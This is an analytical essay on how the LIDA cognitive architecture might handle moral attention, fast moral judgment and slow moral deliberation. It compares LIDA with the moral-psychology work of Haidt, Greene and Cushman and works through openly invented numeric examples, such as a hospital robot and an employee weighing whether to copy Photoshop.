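The post suggests another solution, modeled on the immune system, which makes a great variety of antibodies in advance and multiplies the ones that prove useful. Perhaps specialists could likewise arise at random and survive if they prove useful. But the immune system can test simply for whether something is foreign, and there is no equally simple test for relevance, let alone moral relevance.

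In 2005, Shanahan and Baars cited internet search engines as evidence that a huge memory need not be slow to search. In his encyclopedia entry, Shanahan considers a search for "banana" and "mandolin". The engine quickly finds every page that mentions both, but the mystery, he writes, is how a mind could ever work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. The workspace partly answers this, because a specialist process for bananas can contribute information without being prompted. This works only if such a process exists and treats the present situation as relevant.

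The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, defends the workspace against Fodor, who had concluded that the mind's central reasoning is probably not computation. She points out that a chess program also has to find the few lines of play worth following among far too many, and nobody doubts that it computes. In her view, the relevance problem is a puzzle for research, not a reason to give up on explaining central reasoning as computation. She considers the workspace a plausible answer, though only in outline.

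Schneider also distinguishes two tasks. Cognitive scientists want to explain how people detect relevance, while AI researchers, as she says, have to build an actual system that does it. Her defence addresses the first task. People do notice what is relevant, so a scientist may assume that evolution and experience have equipped their specialists and work out the details later. LIDA's builders cannot assume this, because someone or something has to equip each codelet.

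Shea raises a further difficulty about which specialist should handle which input. Competition settles this when the inputs are very different. A module trained on language can't interpret data from a picture, so the visual module wins. The choice is harder when the same input means different things in different settings, such as "fire!" shouted by a theatre manager or by an actor. Moral cues are often ambiguous in this way. A raised voice could come from someone making a threat, telling a joke or talking to a deaf relative, and a codelet for each might respond strongly.

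Deep neural networks, which now dominate AI, handle this kind of ambiguity much better than earlier programs did. According to Shea, they largely avoid the frame problem because training adjusts their internal weights to reflect which features of the input have mattered in the past, so they don't have to retrieve facts and check them for relevance. But a network that treats context as just more input must be able to respond differently to every context it might encounter, which leads to what Shea calls the "if-then" problem. The difficulty also returns when a task requires explicit reasoning from stored facts, because the system still has to choose which facts to use.

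In 2010, Wallach and colleagues doubted that small programs or neural networks could handle a broad range of inputs with the technology of the time. Neural networks now can. Someone building LIDA today could use one to recognise distress or deception and let its output compete for the broadcast like any other content. But the network would then supply much of the judgment about relevance that the workspace was supposed to explain.

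### Codelets for moral facts

According to the 2011 paper, an agent in a complex environment must not only apply moral rules but also recognise ethically significant situations, tell essential from inessential information, notice when it needs to find out more, and judge what others intend, all within the time available. Attention codelets handle much of this. Wallach and colleagues suggest that thousands of them could search for morally relevant considerations in every cycle. Their only examples are codelets sensitive to facial and vocal expressions, but one can imagine others that detect broken promises, a lack of consent, or someone forgotten at the back of a queue.

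Simple codelets would need little computing power. If 5,000 of them each checked 200 items in the situational model ten times a second, they would make 10 million checks a second, which is little work for a modern computer. The number of checks rises only in proportion to the number of codelets, whereas the utilitarian machine's computation grew tenfold with every step it looked ahead.

However, moral significance often lies in combinations of facts. If a man in a rage asks for the return of a knife he lent, the request, the knife and the rage are not reasons to refuse on their own, but together they are. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three items from 200, so 5,000 codelets that checked every trio would need about 66 billion checks a second. Codelets could skip most of the combinations, but the designer would have to know which ones are safe to skip. Alternatively, structure-building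 codelets could link the three facts first, so that an attention codelet has only one thing to find, but they would then have to recognise which links are worth making.

### A small example

A hospital robot is taking lunch to a patient. The numbers here are invented, and the rule for combining them is too, since Franklin's group names the factors that determine a coalition's strength without giving a formula. Leaving out the effect of earlier winners, suppose that the strength is the product of the other three:

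coalition's activation = activation of its contents × codelet's base-level activation × match

| In the situational model | Contents | Codelet's base level | Match | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch is late | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| A trolley is in the way | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| A patient is crying | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| A doctor is giving someone bad news behind a curtain | 0.3 | No codelet | – | None |

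The late lunch wins the first cycle and the robot speeds up. Suppose the activation of "lunch is late" then falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which reduces its coalition to 0.18. The trolley wins the next cycle and the robot steers round it. In the third cycle the crying patient wins with 0.28. At five to ten cycles a second, the delay is well under a second, so a low weight does little harm on a quiet ward. On a busy ward, where every cycle contains something stronger than 0.28, the crying patient keeps losing until the robot has gone past and the content fades from the model.

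Nothing comparable helps the conversation behind the curtain reach the broadcast. The default codelet picks up whatever is most active, so it ignores the conversation as long as anything else in the model has an activation above 0.3. Even if the conversation did become the most active content, a default codelet with a base level of 0.1 would give it a strength of only 0.03. So the robot rolls up to the bed with its camera and microphone running. Even if the conversation did reach the broadcast, the robot could not respond to its privacy unless a structure-building codelet could recognise that a conversation is private.

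The designers might try to make the robot more sensitive to distress by raising the codelet's base level from 0.5 to 1.0. The crying patient's coalition would then score 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.56, which beats the trolley but not the late lunch. To win immediately, the content itself has to be more active, and in LIDA that depends largely on feelings. According to the 2010 paper, feelings attached to a piece of content play a major role in setting the strength of its coalition. If a feeling of concern also raised the activation of "a patient is crying" to 0.95, the coalition would reach 0.76 and win in the first cycle.

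Seager gives emotions the same role in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, which develops Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotional responses are nature's solution to the problem of relevance because they quickly direct attention to what matters in the surroundings. If he is right, LIDA's reliance on feelings is one of its most promising features for moral purposes, and it is more serious that the software still lacked emotions in 2016. The approach also depends on the system having the right feelings, because a robot that felt nothing about privacy would still not notice that privacy mattered behind the curtain.

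Greater sensitivity brings more false alarms, which could cause the crowding problem raised in the blog. Suppose there are 1,000 moral codelets, and in any cycle each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly producing a coalition strong enough to win. The chance that none of them does so is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so a false alarm could take over the broadcast in nearly two cycles out of three. To reduce that to one cycle in a hundred, each codelet would have to be wrong only about once in 100,000 cycles. Even then, at five to ten cycles a second, there would be a false alarm every ten to twenty seconds.

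### Designed or discovered?

Within two paragraphs, the 2011 paper says both that moral codelets "would need to be designed" for LIDA to engage in moral deliberation and that "no one needs to specify in advance" the considerations that influence a situation or the criteria for evaluating a scenario. The 2010 paper also says that someone will have to design the codelets, but it makes a more cautious claim for them. It calls the framework "indefinitely extensible", meaning that designers can keep adding codelets for whatever else turns out to matter.

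The claims are compatible if the second is about particular situations. The designers of the hospital robot would not have to foresee a ward with a late lunch, a trolley and a crying patient. They would write a codelet for each kind of thing, and the combination would emerge when the robot met it. This is an advantage over a program that needs a rule for every type of case, and it is probably what Wallach and colleagues had in mind.

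The two claims are incompatible if the second is about kinds of consideration. Somebody has to decide to include a codelet for distress, and in the example nobody decided to include one for privacy. Somebody also has to specify the criteria. When the designers gave lateness a base level of 0.9 and distress 0.5, they were ranking the two, whether or not they thought of it as a moral judgment. The conflict would disappear if LIDA could create its own codelets and adjust their weights from experience, but in 2010 this kind of learning was still an idea, and Franklin's group had not yet designed it.

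Extensibility reduces the tension but does not remove it. Engineers can add a new process to a workspace without modifying the existing ones, which Shanahan and Baars count as a strength. The hospital could therefore add a privacy codelet after the first complaint. But the new codelet would enter the same competition and win cycles that would otherwise go to the distress codelet. The robot would then treat crying patients worse even though the old codelets ran unchanged, so engineers would have to retest the whole system after each addition.

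Engineers also need to find out when a codelet is missing. LIDA's expectation codelets bring a result to consciousness when it differs from what the agent predicted. If the robot predicts only that lunch will arrive, and lunch arrives, these codelets find no discrepancy. The patient behind the curtain would have to complain to a person for engineers to learn of the problem.

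## Fast moral judgment and slow moral deliberation

When morally relevant information is broadcast, a LIDA agent can respond within the same cycle or deliberate first. Wallach and colleagues argued in 2010 that people almost always respond within one cycle, even in moral matters, and deliberate only occasionally, for instance when they face a dilemma. Psychologists had been debating for a decade how much moral reasoning people do, and the LIDA proposal drew on both sides.

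### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg assumed that people reach moral judgments by reasoning. Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that a quick intuition usually settles the judgment, and the person constructs reasons for it afterwards.

The best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who agree to have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Most people condemn this and mention birth defects or damage to the family. When an interviewer points out that the story rules these out, many abandon their reasons but keep their judgment, which Haidt's group called moral dumbfounding. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes such failures to justify firm convictions as a central motive for challenging the older view.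 The example is less decisive than it looks, because Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants did not believe the siblings would come to no harm, in which case their original reason still stood.

Haidt called his model social intuitionist because he thought a person's reasons mostly influence other people's judgments. One person's argument, or simply their disapproval, can give someone else a new intuition. He allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment alone, but thought this was rare.

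In 2011, Wallach and colleagues adopted Haidt's word "judgments" for LIDA's fast, unconscious choices, and warned that these can include prejudices against outsiders. They also cited experiments in which small changes in circumstances altered how people behaved. In one, from 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson had seminary students walk past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to another building. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. A LIDA agent could also fail to help if information about its lateness, rather than about the man, kept being selected for the global broadcast.

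LIDA has no counterpart to the social part of Haidt's model. In 2010, Wallach and his co-authors asked whether anyone can understand morality without a full description of its social side, and they had not yet given LIDA a theory of mind.

### The case for reasoning

Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene replied to Haidt in the same 2010 volume of *Topics in Cognitive Science* that carried the LIDA paper. They argued that people sometimes give up an intuition they cannot justify, and that people consciously apply moral principles and hold back automatic biases. Cushman and Greene (2011) added that people's justifications may be less empty than dumbfounding suggests. People who condemn incest tend to appeal to harm, and other experiments show that people reason explicitly about how to minimise harm.

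In 2012 Paxton, Greene and Leo Ungar tested this with the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when participants had to think for two minutes before answering. This is good evidence that reasons can change moral judgments, at least when someone else supplies the reasons and there is time to consider them. In LIDA, two minutes would be 600 to 1,200 cycles.

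### Greene's two processes

Greene's own theory gives intuition and reasoning separate roles. It grew out of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. Most people approve of flipping the switch, and few approve of pushing, although each act kills one person and saves five.

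In 2001, Greene and four colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The moral ones were either "personal", like pushing, or "impersonal", like flipping the switch. Participants read each dilemma on a screen and pressed a button to say whether the proposed action was appropriate.

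Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. Participants also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Greene concluded that a fast emotional process makes people reject pushing, while a slower, controlled process lets them compare how many lives each choice would save. On this theory, deontological judgments, which prohibit certain acts whatever their results, come mainly from emotion, and utilitarian judgments come mainly from reasoning.

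The evidence from 2001 was weak because the samples were small and the "emotional" areas are also active when people think about others or recall their own past. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone had quickly rejected the proposed action. But other evidence supports the theory. A distracting mental task slows utilitarian judgments in personal dilemmas without slowing duty-based ones, and people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps bring emotion into decisions, are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

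Later work has made the division between fast and slow moral judgment less clear. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports three studies in which people solved dilemmas while doing a demanding second task. Even those who gave duty-based answers were less confident when duty and consequences conflicted, and the second task did not remove this effect. Both considerations therefore seem to come to mind quickly, which leaves slow reasoning to settle the conflict between them.

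### Learning from actions or from outcomes

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in 2013 that "emotion" and "reason" were the wrong names for the two processes. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't lead anyone to act unless they also care about the five people, and a gut reaction against pushing someone requires information processing to distinguish pushing from flipping a switch. Cushman proposed that one process assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes. He took both from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward.

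The action-based process stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

If an action has a value of 1.3, brings a reward of 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.3, its value rises to 1.51. An action that leads to another valuable action also gains value, so a long sequence can become attractive step by step. To choose, the agent looks up the stored values without predicting anything. The outcome-based process uses a model of the world to predict what each action will lead to and picks the best result. This is more flexible but takes much more computation.

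A well-known experiment on rats shows the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it wants no more and returns it to the lever. In some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because pressing itself has acquired value.

Cushman thinks that pushing people has a similar history. Since childhood, pushing has usually led to tears or punishment, whereas flipping switches has not. The outcome-based process meanwhile compares one death with five. His experiments offer some support. When volunteers "shot" an experimenter with a fake gun or hit a plastic doll against a table, their blood vessels constricted more, a sign of aversion, than those of people who only watched or made similar harmless movements. The volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, so they seem to have been reacting to the action itself.

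Cushman accepted that this kind of learning cannot explain every moral aversion, since the aversion to sibling incest appears to be partly innate. Molly Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) adds a third system that responds reflexively to rewards and punishments.

### LIDA's four ways of choosing an action

In 2010, Wallach and colleagues distinguished four ways LIDA can select an action and illustrated each with something a driver does. LIDA therefore doesn't divide into a single fast system and a single slow one.

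| Way of selecting | What the driver does | Time scale | Role of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Brakes and swerves when a car cuts in | Under about 50 ms | None |
| Automatised action | Makes small steering corrections on a quiet, straight road | Five to ten a second, or faster | Usually none |
| Consciously mediated selection | Turns left at the right junction | Five to ten a second | Supplies the information, but the choice is unconscious |
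| Volitional decision-making | Plans a route to the airport | Seconds, or much longer | The driver deliberates consciously |

A driver who could only deliberate would often decide too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres during three seconds of thought, compared with 4 metres in one 300-millisecond cycle and 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds.

Wallach and colleagues modelled the alarm on a brain pathway that carries sensory information to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, without passing through the sensory cortex. In LIDA, a learned pattern in perceptual memory triggers an action template without going through the workspace, the broadcast or the competition between actions. The normal cycle continues in parallel, so the driver becomes conscious of the danger at about the moment of braking.

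Franklin's group estimates that human perception alone takes longer than 50 milliseconds, so an alarm this fast must rely on something cruder than a recognised object. It might react to a shape rushing at the windscreen, but it could not check whether there is a cyclist in the next lane.

In automatised actions, each step sets off the next. After years of practice, a runner's strides work this way, so the runner is free to enjoy the autumn leaves. Deliberate choices can also become habits through repetition.

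Consciously mediated selection is harder to place in Cushman's scheme. Each of LIDA's action templates includes an expected result, so the agent looks one step ahead, as in the outcome-based process. But feelings also strengthen a template directly, much as a stored value would. A LIDA rat that was no longer hungry would lose the feeling that had strengthened "press the lever" and would probably stop pressing, unless it had automatised the movement.

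### Sloman's three levels

Wallach and colleagues also used a 1999 scheme by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, which distinguishes three levels at which an agent can control its behaviour.

- **Reactive:** a situation triggers an action fairly directly, as in many insects. The trigger can be intricate, but the agent does not lay out several possible actions and evaluate them before it acts.
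- **Deliberative:** the agent does exactly that, using a short-term store where it can try out actions without performing them. In LIDA, this store is the workspace.
- **Metacognitive:** the agent monitors its own deliberation and can question the criteria it has been using.

Alarms and automatised actions are reactive, volitional decisions are deliberative, and consciously mediated selection lies between them. Several templates compete before the agent acts, which resembles choosing among alternatives, but the agent does not build up the templates and compare them in the workspace. Wallach and colleagues treat single-cycle moral responses as reflexive, which puts these responses on the reactive side. In their account, each step of deliberation, such as adding a detail to an imagined scene, is also a reactive process.

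None of the four ways of choosing an action corresponds to the metacognitive level, which Wallach and colleagues planned to add only after the deliberative level was complete. This gap is important because the metacognitive level is where people ask whether a rule they have been following is a good one. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* (2023) describes a program that monitors itself in a modest way, by learning how much weight to give to moral rules and how much to costs and benefits. In a large online experiment, the program captured how people learn to make moral decisions. However, it adjusts the balance between two given methods and does not question the rules themselves.

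### Fast does not mean unconscious

LIDA's single-cycle choices resemble Haidt's intuitions and Greene's emotional process up to a point, and its volitional decisions might be compared to reasoning. For Haidt, a moral intuition appears in consciousness without the person being aware of the steps that led to it. On LIDA's account, a nurse might likewise be conscious of a patient's grimace and reach out to help without being conscious of choosing to.

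But the grimace must first win the competition for the global broadcast. Only alarms and automatised actions can bypass this step, so most of LIDA's fast moral judgments depend on consciousness in the functional sense. LIDA's distinction between choices made in one cycle and choices made over many therefore differs from the distinction between fast, unconscious intuition and slow, conscious reasoning.

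The time scales differ as well. Participants in Greene's experiment typically took several seconds to respond, although they spent some of that time reading the question. Five seconds is 25 to 50 LIDA cycles, which is long enough for deliberation. An answer that counted as fast in the scanner could therefore still involve deliberation in LIDA's terms.

Haidt and Greene also mostly asked people to judge what characters in a story did or might do, whereas a LIDA cycle ends with the agent itself acting. To give such a judgment, a LIDA agent would need the thought "that is wrong" to win the competition for broadcast, and would then need to select the action of saying so. Wallach and colleagues do not explain how an agent would form a judgment about someone else's conduct, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about their account.

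### Where the rules come in

Greene's theory and LIDA differ most on rules. In Greene's theory, a prohibition such as "do not kill" gets its force mainly from a fast emotional reaction. In LIDA, rules usually enter through slow deliberation. If an employee thinks of copying the company's software onto a home computer, that idea retrieves "do not steal" from long-term memory, and the rule becomes conscious as an objection in a later cycle.

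Some evidence supports LIDA's arrangement. Kara-Yakoubian's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If reflection mainly involved counting lives, it should have had the opposite effect. Paxton and Greene had also included duty-based principles among those that people apply by reasoning.

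Cushman's scheme offers a way to combine the two views. He suggested that the brain can attach value to mental actions as well as physical ones, including bringing a rule to mind. A person might then recall "do not steal" out of habit and apply it deliberately. LIDA's attention codelets determine which rules reach consciousness, so they could acquire such habits if Franklin's group gave them the planned ability to learn.

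LIDA also implies that distraction should noticeably slow all deliberation, including deliberation about rules. In Greene's theory, distraction should slow utilitarian reasoning in particular, so experimenters could test the difference. Suppose an agent runs ten cycles a second and a distracting task wins half the broadcasts at random. A deliberation that needs 30 broadcasts would take about six seconds instead of three, while a judgment that needs only one would take an extra tenth of a second on average.

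The experiments with distracting tasks seem to favour Greene, because the distraction did not slow duty-based judgments. But LIDA can also accommodate this result. Wallach and colleagues allow a frequently used rule to become automatic and associated with negative feelings, after which applying it no longer requires deliberation. For such experiments to test LIDA, Wallach and colleagues would have to say in advance which rules people have automatised.

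### A test with CLARION

Models of moral judgment can be tested more strictly than this. Psychologists had already compared the choices of MoralDM, an earlier program, with those of people, and in 2018 Bretz and Sun built two rival models in CLARION, Sun's cognitive architecture. Hajdas (2025) summarises their work in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* Both models rated how permissible it was to sacrifice someone in versions of the trolley problem, such as pushing a person onto the track or dropping them there by pressing a button. Bretz and Sun then compared the models' ratings and response speeds with those of human participants.

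The first model was based on the theory that emotion and reason conflict, and it combined fast duty-based reactions with slower utilitarian calculation. It reproduced some of the human results but failed on impersonal dilemmas. The second model had no strict division between emotion and reason. Its unconscious and explicit processes worked together, and both responded to the agent's motives. It reproduced all the main features of the human data.

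The comparison has weaknesses. Sun designed the architecture and contributed to both models, and the second model is based on his own theory of motivation. Extra motives may also give a model more ways to fit known results. A better test would have the models predict the results of new experiments. Even so, Bretz and Sun showed that a specific version of the emotion-versus-reason theory failed where another model succeeded.

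The result gives LIDA a little indirect support, because LIDA also uses feelings to motivate both its fast choices and its deliberation. The result does not support LIDA's global broadcast, which CLARION lacks. Of the nine implemented systems that Hajdas reviewed, three model human moral judgment, and none of the three uses LIDA. Nobody has tested LIDA's account of moral judgment in a comparable way. As late as 2016, anyone attempting such a test would first have had to write missing parts of the software, including emotions and volitional decision-making.

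## Deliberation by proposal, objection and timer

Volitional decision-making is the slowest of LIDA's four ways of choosing an action, and the one meant for moral dilemmas. Ideas for and against an action come to consciousness one after another over many cycles, until the agent acts or turns to something else. Wallach and his co-authors based the design on the work of the American psychologist William James, which reached them through Baars.

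### James on getting out of bed

James set out his theory in 1890, in a chapter on the will (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). He argued that often nothing has to happen in the mind between thinking of a movement and making it. Someone who notices dust on their sleeve during a conversation brushes it off without deciding to. James thought this was the normal case, and that the idea of an action leads to the action unless another idea, present at the same time, blocks it.

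James's main example is getting up on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. The person thinks of the day's duties and resolves to get up, but thoughts of the warm bed and the cold air keep them there. Then their mind wanders, the idea of getting up returns when nothing opposes it, and they find they have got up. James said this case contained the data for "an entire psychology of volition".

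James saw deliberation as a more complicated version of the same process. The idea of an act is in the mind along with other ideas that reinforce or inhibit it, and these other ideas are the person's reasons or motives. Deliberation can last for weeks, and a motive that felt urgent yesterday may feel weak today. He also described two motives that affect only the timing of a decision: impatience with indecision, and dread of doing something irrevocable. LIDA has a version of the impatience but not of the dread.

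### Baars's version

In his 1988 book, Baars fitted James's theory into the global workspace. When the image of a goal becomes conscious, the broadcast reaches the specialist processes that can carry it out, and they do so by default. The broadcast also reaches every other specialist, and any that detects a problem can compete to replace the image before the action begins, a process Baars called editing. He considered an action voluntary if the other specialists had a chance to edit its conscious parts.

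Editing takes time, so an action can happen before editing stops it. Baars thought slips of the tongue happen this way. He and his colleagues induced such slips in the laboratory, for example by showing people "dart board" and "dark bowl" so that they said "darn bore" instead of "barn door". Slips that produced nonsense, bad grammar or an embarrassing sentence were rarer than similar slips that didn't. When the expected slip was sexual, the electrical conductivity of people's skin, which rises with surprise, went up even if they avoided the slip.

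People therefore seem to catch some errors before making them. Baars's theory requires the faulty plans to be conscious, but he accepted that he could not be sure they were. Stopping a slip in a fraction of a second is also very different from weighing a moral objection, so these experiments give only modest support to a theory of deliberation.

### The procedure

Wallach and colleagues turned James's reinforcing and inhibiting ideas into three kinds of attention codelets: proposers, objectors and supporters. They give the example of a thirsty person deciding what to drink. A proposer brings orange juice to mind, and an objector brings up the idea that it is too sweet. Another proposer brings up beer, and another objector brings up the idea that it is too early in the day. A supporter then brings up the idea that orange juice is more nutritious. Nothing else comes to mind, so the person drinks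 the juice.

As an algorithm, the process looks like this:

1. A proposer's coalition wins the competition, and the global workspace broadcasts the proposal.
2. The proposal matches a "volitional" template in procedural memory. The template produces a sequence of internal actions, and the agent selects the first of them.
3. This action creates a timekeeper codelet, starts its timer and writes the proposal into the workspace as a node.
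4. The node cues memories, and objectors and supporters that respond to it form coalitions.
5. If an objection wins the broadcast, the timekeeper stops and resets the timer. If support or another proposal wins, the timekeeper restarts it, each time for a little less time.
6. If the timer runs out, a template for carrying out the proposal enters action selection with a high activation, and the agent will almost certainly act on it unless a crisis intervenes.

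A proposal that meets no objection passes quickly. IDA chose which job to offer a sailor in a similar way, and Franklin wrote that this let it "deliberate much as we humans do".

Wallach and colleagues do not say whether a proposer can restart the timer by bringing up the same proposal again, or what happens if two proposals are both unopposed. In their 2010 account, the agent takes the timer running out to mean that there are no more objections. In their 2011 summary, they wrote that deliberation ends when there is no objection or when the timer rings, as if these were separate events.

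In the orange juice example, nobody answers the objection that the juice is too sweet. It simply doesn't come up again.

### Copying Photoshop

In the 2010 paper's moral example, an employee wants to copy the company's Photoshop software onto a home computer. Photoshop is an expensive image editor that the employee has learned to use at work. An objector brings to mind that copying it would be illegal and would be stealing. A supporter adds that the employee would use it on projects for the company, which owns the software. Another objector objects that the employee would also use it for personal projects, and the reply is that most of the work would still be for the company.

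The objection relies on the rule "thou shalt not steal". LIDA keeps rules in semantic memory, the part of declarative memory that holds general knowledge, and a retrieved rule appears in the workspace as nodes and links. In Wallach and colleagues' example, the proposal to copy Photoshop in the workspace cues this rule because the employee already associates copying with stealing. An objector then forms a coalition with the content "don't copy Photoshop; that would be stealing". When that coalition wins the broadcast, the timekeeper stops the timer. Supporters can invoke rules in the same way. For example, the employee might remember a promise to finish a project over the weekend.

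A rule in LIDA affects a decision only if the agent has learned the association, memory returns the rule, an objector responds to it, and the objector's coalition wins before the timer runs out. Otherwise the agent can still break the rule. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, the rule would stop the timer in about 66 per cent of cases (0.9⁴). This unreliability is probably realistic as psychology, since people who would never steal from a shop may copy software without thinking of theft. It is less attractive as engineering, because designers usually want a machine to obey a rule every time.

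Much of the employee's argument is about whether the rule applies. James thought that people who settle a question by reasoning usually do so by finding a description that brings the case under a principle they already act on, and he noted that real dilemmas do not come labeled. The employee can think of the act as stealing or as working from home. In LIDA, both descriptions can come to consciousness, but the procedure has no step for working out which is more accurate.

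When frequent use makes a rule automatic, the rule becomes a new node in perceptual memory, such as "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it". Once the node is strong enough, its presence in the workspace inhibits the proposers, so they never propose copying. This saves time, but the agent also stops looking for exceptions, so any mistake in the rule becomes harder to notice.

### What starts a deliberation

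Copying software does not always call for deliberation. Some licences allow installation on two computers, and an employee who has often copied software under such a licence may have a template that wins in a single cycle. But the agent can learn this template only after choosing the action by deliberation at least once. Wallach and colleagues say that novelty is the usual trigger for deliberation. No learned response fits a new situation well, so the agent has to attend to it for longer, and proposals and objections come to mind.

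Novelty is an imperfect sign that a situation needs moral thought. Suppose the company switches to a licence that covers only one computer. The office and the software look the same, so the old template still fits, and the employee copies the program without hesitation. The employee would hesitate only if an attention codelet noticed the new licence and made the situation seem unfamiliar. Wallach and colleagues don't say what happens when an ordinary template and the volitional template both match the broadcast.

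Deliberate choices can turn into habits, so an agent that makes a poor decision in a hurry could later repeat it in a single cycle without reconsidering it. Baars made a similar point about people, whose actions still reflect choices they once made consciously and no longer think about.

### Testing plans in imagination

Many moral decisions involve more than saying yes or no to a single proposal. Wallach and colleagues describe an architect who must design a house for a wooded lot while saving as many trees as possible. During training, the architect learned sequences of internal actions for placing rooms in an imagined floor plan, and others for judging a plan by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria. The architect then chooses between the plans through volitional decision-making.

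The architect builds the imagined plans in the workspace but can also draw them on paper, which makes the drawing an extension of the workspace. A plan that requires felling an old oak might cue an objection, and according to Wallach and colleagues, the agent could respond in the next cycle by simply making a small change to the plan. The architect might move the garage a few metres, see whether the revised plan cues another objection, and continue until it doesn't, all before any tree is felled.

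This works only if the architect starts with sensible plans. Six rooms can be placed in eight possible positions in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 ways. If building and judging each plan took 20 cycles, at ten cycles a second, going through them all would take more than 11 hours, and a real design has many more than eight possible positions. The learned sequences therefore have to skip nearly all the bad plans without examining them. Wallach and his co-authors acknowledge that LIDA, like other AI methods that test plans this way, may not be able to handle complex scenarios.

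### How an argument ends

Objections and replies could alternate indefinitely. Wallach and colleagues give LIDA three safeguards against this:

- Whenever a proposer, objector or supporter succeeds in bringing its content to consciousness, its activation falls, so it is less likely to win again.
- The timekeeper is impatient, meaning that it sets the timer for a shorter period at each restart.
- A metacognitive process could monitor the deliberation, decide that it has gone on long enough and choose an option. They had not yet implemented this.

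When a decision has a deadline, an attention codelet also gains activation as the deadline approaches, and its reminders shorten the timer further.

The timer can only end a deliberation in favour of acting. An objection prevails when the proposers and supporters become too weak to compete with the agent's other concerns, and the agent then stops thinking about the matter without having decided against it. Shortening the timer thus makes it easier to act but not to refrain. Designers could partly correct this by adding proposers for refraining, such as "leave the software at work", which could be adopted when the timer runs out, like any other proposal.

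James's dread of the irrevocable would also help if the timekeeper allowed more time for actions that are hard to undo. The architect would then have longer to decide about felling a tree than the employee would about a program that can be deleted later. This would match how careful people behave and would be a small change to the design.

### A small simulation

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies some of the rules to show how they interact. The proposer starts with an activation of 0.80, the supporter with 0.65 and the objector with 0.90. Each win reduces the winner's activation by a quarter. To win, a coalition must also beat a thought about unread email, whose activation stays at 0.50.

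The timer starts at eight cycles and is one cycle shorter each time it restarts. An objection reaches consciousness three cycles after the timer starts, because the agent has to retrieve the rule. The proposer and supporter compete only while the timer is stopped, and the objector competes only while it is running.

| Cycle | What comes to consciousness | Activation | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy Photoshop onto the home computer | 0.80 | Starts at 8 |
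| 4 | That would be stealing | 0.90 | Stops |
| 5 | Most of the work would be for the company | 0.65 | Restarts at 7 |
| 8 | That would be stealing | 0.68 | Stops |
| 9 | Copy Photoshop onto the home computer | 0.60 | Restarts at 6 |
| 12 | That would be stealing | 0.51 | Stops |
| 13 | Unread email | 0.50 | Stays stopped |

By cycle 13 the proposer's activation has fallen to 0.45 and the supporter's to 0.49, so both lose to the email. The employee does not copy the software.

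Suppose that the employee wants Photoshop slightly more, and the proposer starts at 0.90 instead of 0.80. The proposer can now win three times, at 0.90, 0.68 and 0.51, and the supporter wins once, so the timer starts four times. The objector stops it three times, but by the fourth its activation is only 0.38 and it loses to the email. The timer runs out and the employee copies the software, although the case against copying is the same as before and nobody has answered it. Even if the objector had started at 1.00, its activation would have fallen to 0.42 by then and it would still have lost.

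The result also depends on how many codelets each side has. If a second objector brought up the employee's personal projects, as in the original example, it could stop the timer a fourth time. Baars similarly suggests that a decision can be like a vote, in which rival coalitions of specialists build up behind each option.

An objection can also lose because it arrives too late. If the proposer is back at 0.80 but the timekeeper makes each restart three cycles shorter instead of one, the timer runs for eight cycles, then five, then two. On the third run it reaches zero at cycle 11, one cycle before the objection would have arrived, and the employee copies the software, even though the objector's activation of 0.51 was enough to win. Baars used the same kind of race to explain slips of the tongue.

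Even if the employee lets the matter drop, it may come up again. Baars points out that unresolved personal concerns tend to come back to mind, and he suggests that important goals may win by "sheer persistence". Suppose the employee thinks of copying Photoshop once every working day, and that the objection prevails 95 per cent of the time. The proposal has to succeed only once, and the chance that the objection prevails on 20 days in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The objection's only advantage is that repeated use may turn the rule into a habit, after which the temptation no longer arises.

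### Strong objections and sound ones

Wallach and his co-authors acknowledged much of this in their 2010 paper. They wrote that strong proposals will in time prevail over weak objections, and that moral deliberation rarely removes every objection even with plenty of time. They also wrote that a LIDA agent may act on strong impulses without considering what others need, and called the model "morally neutral".

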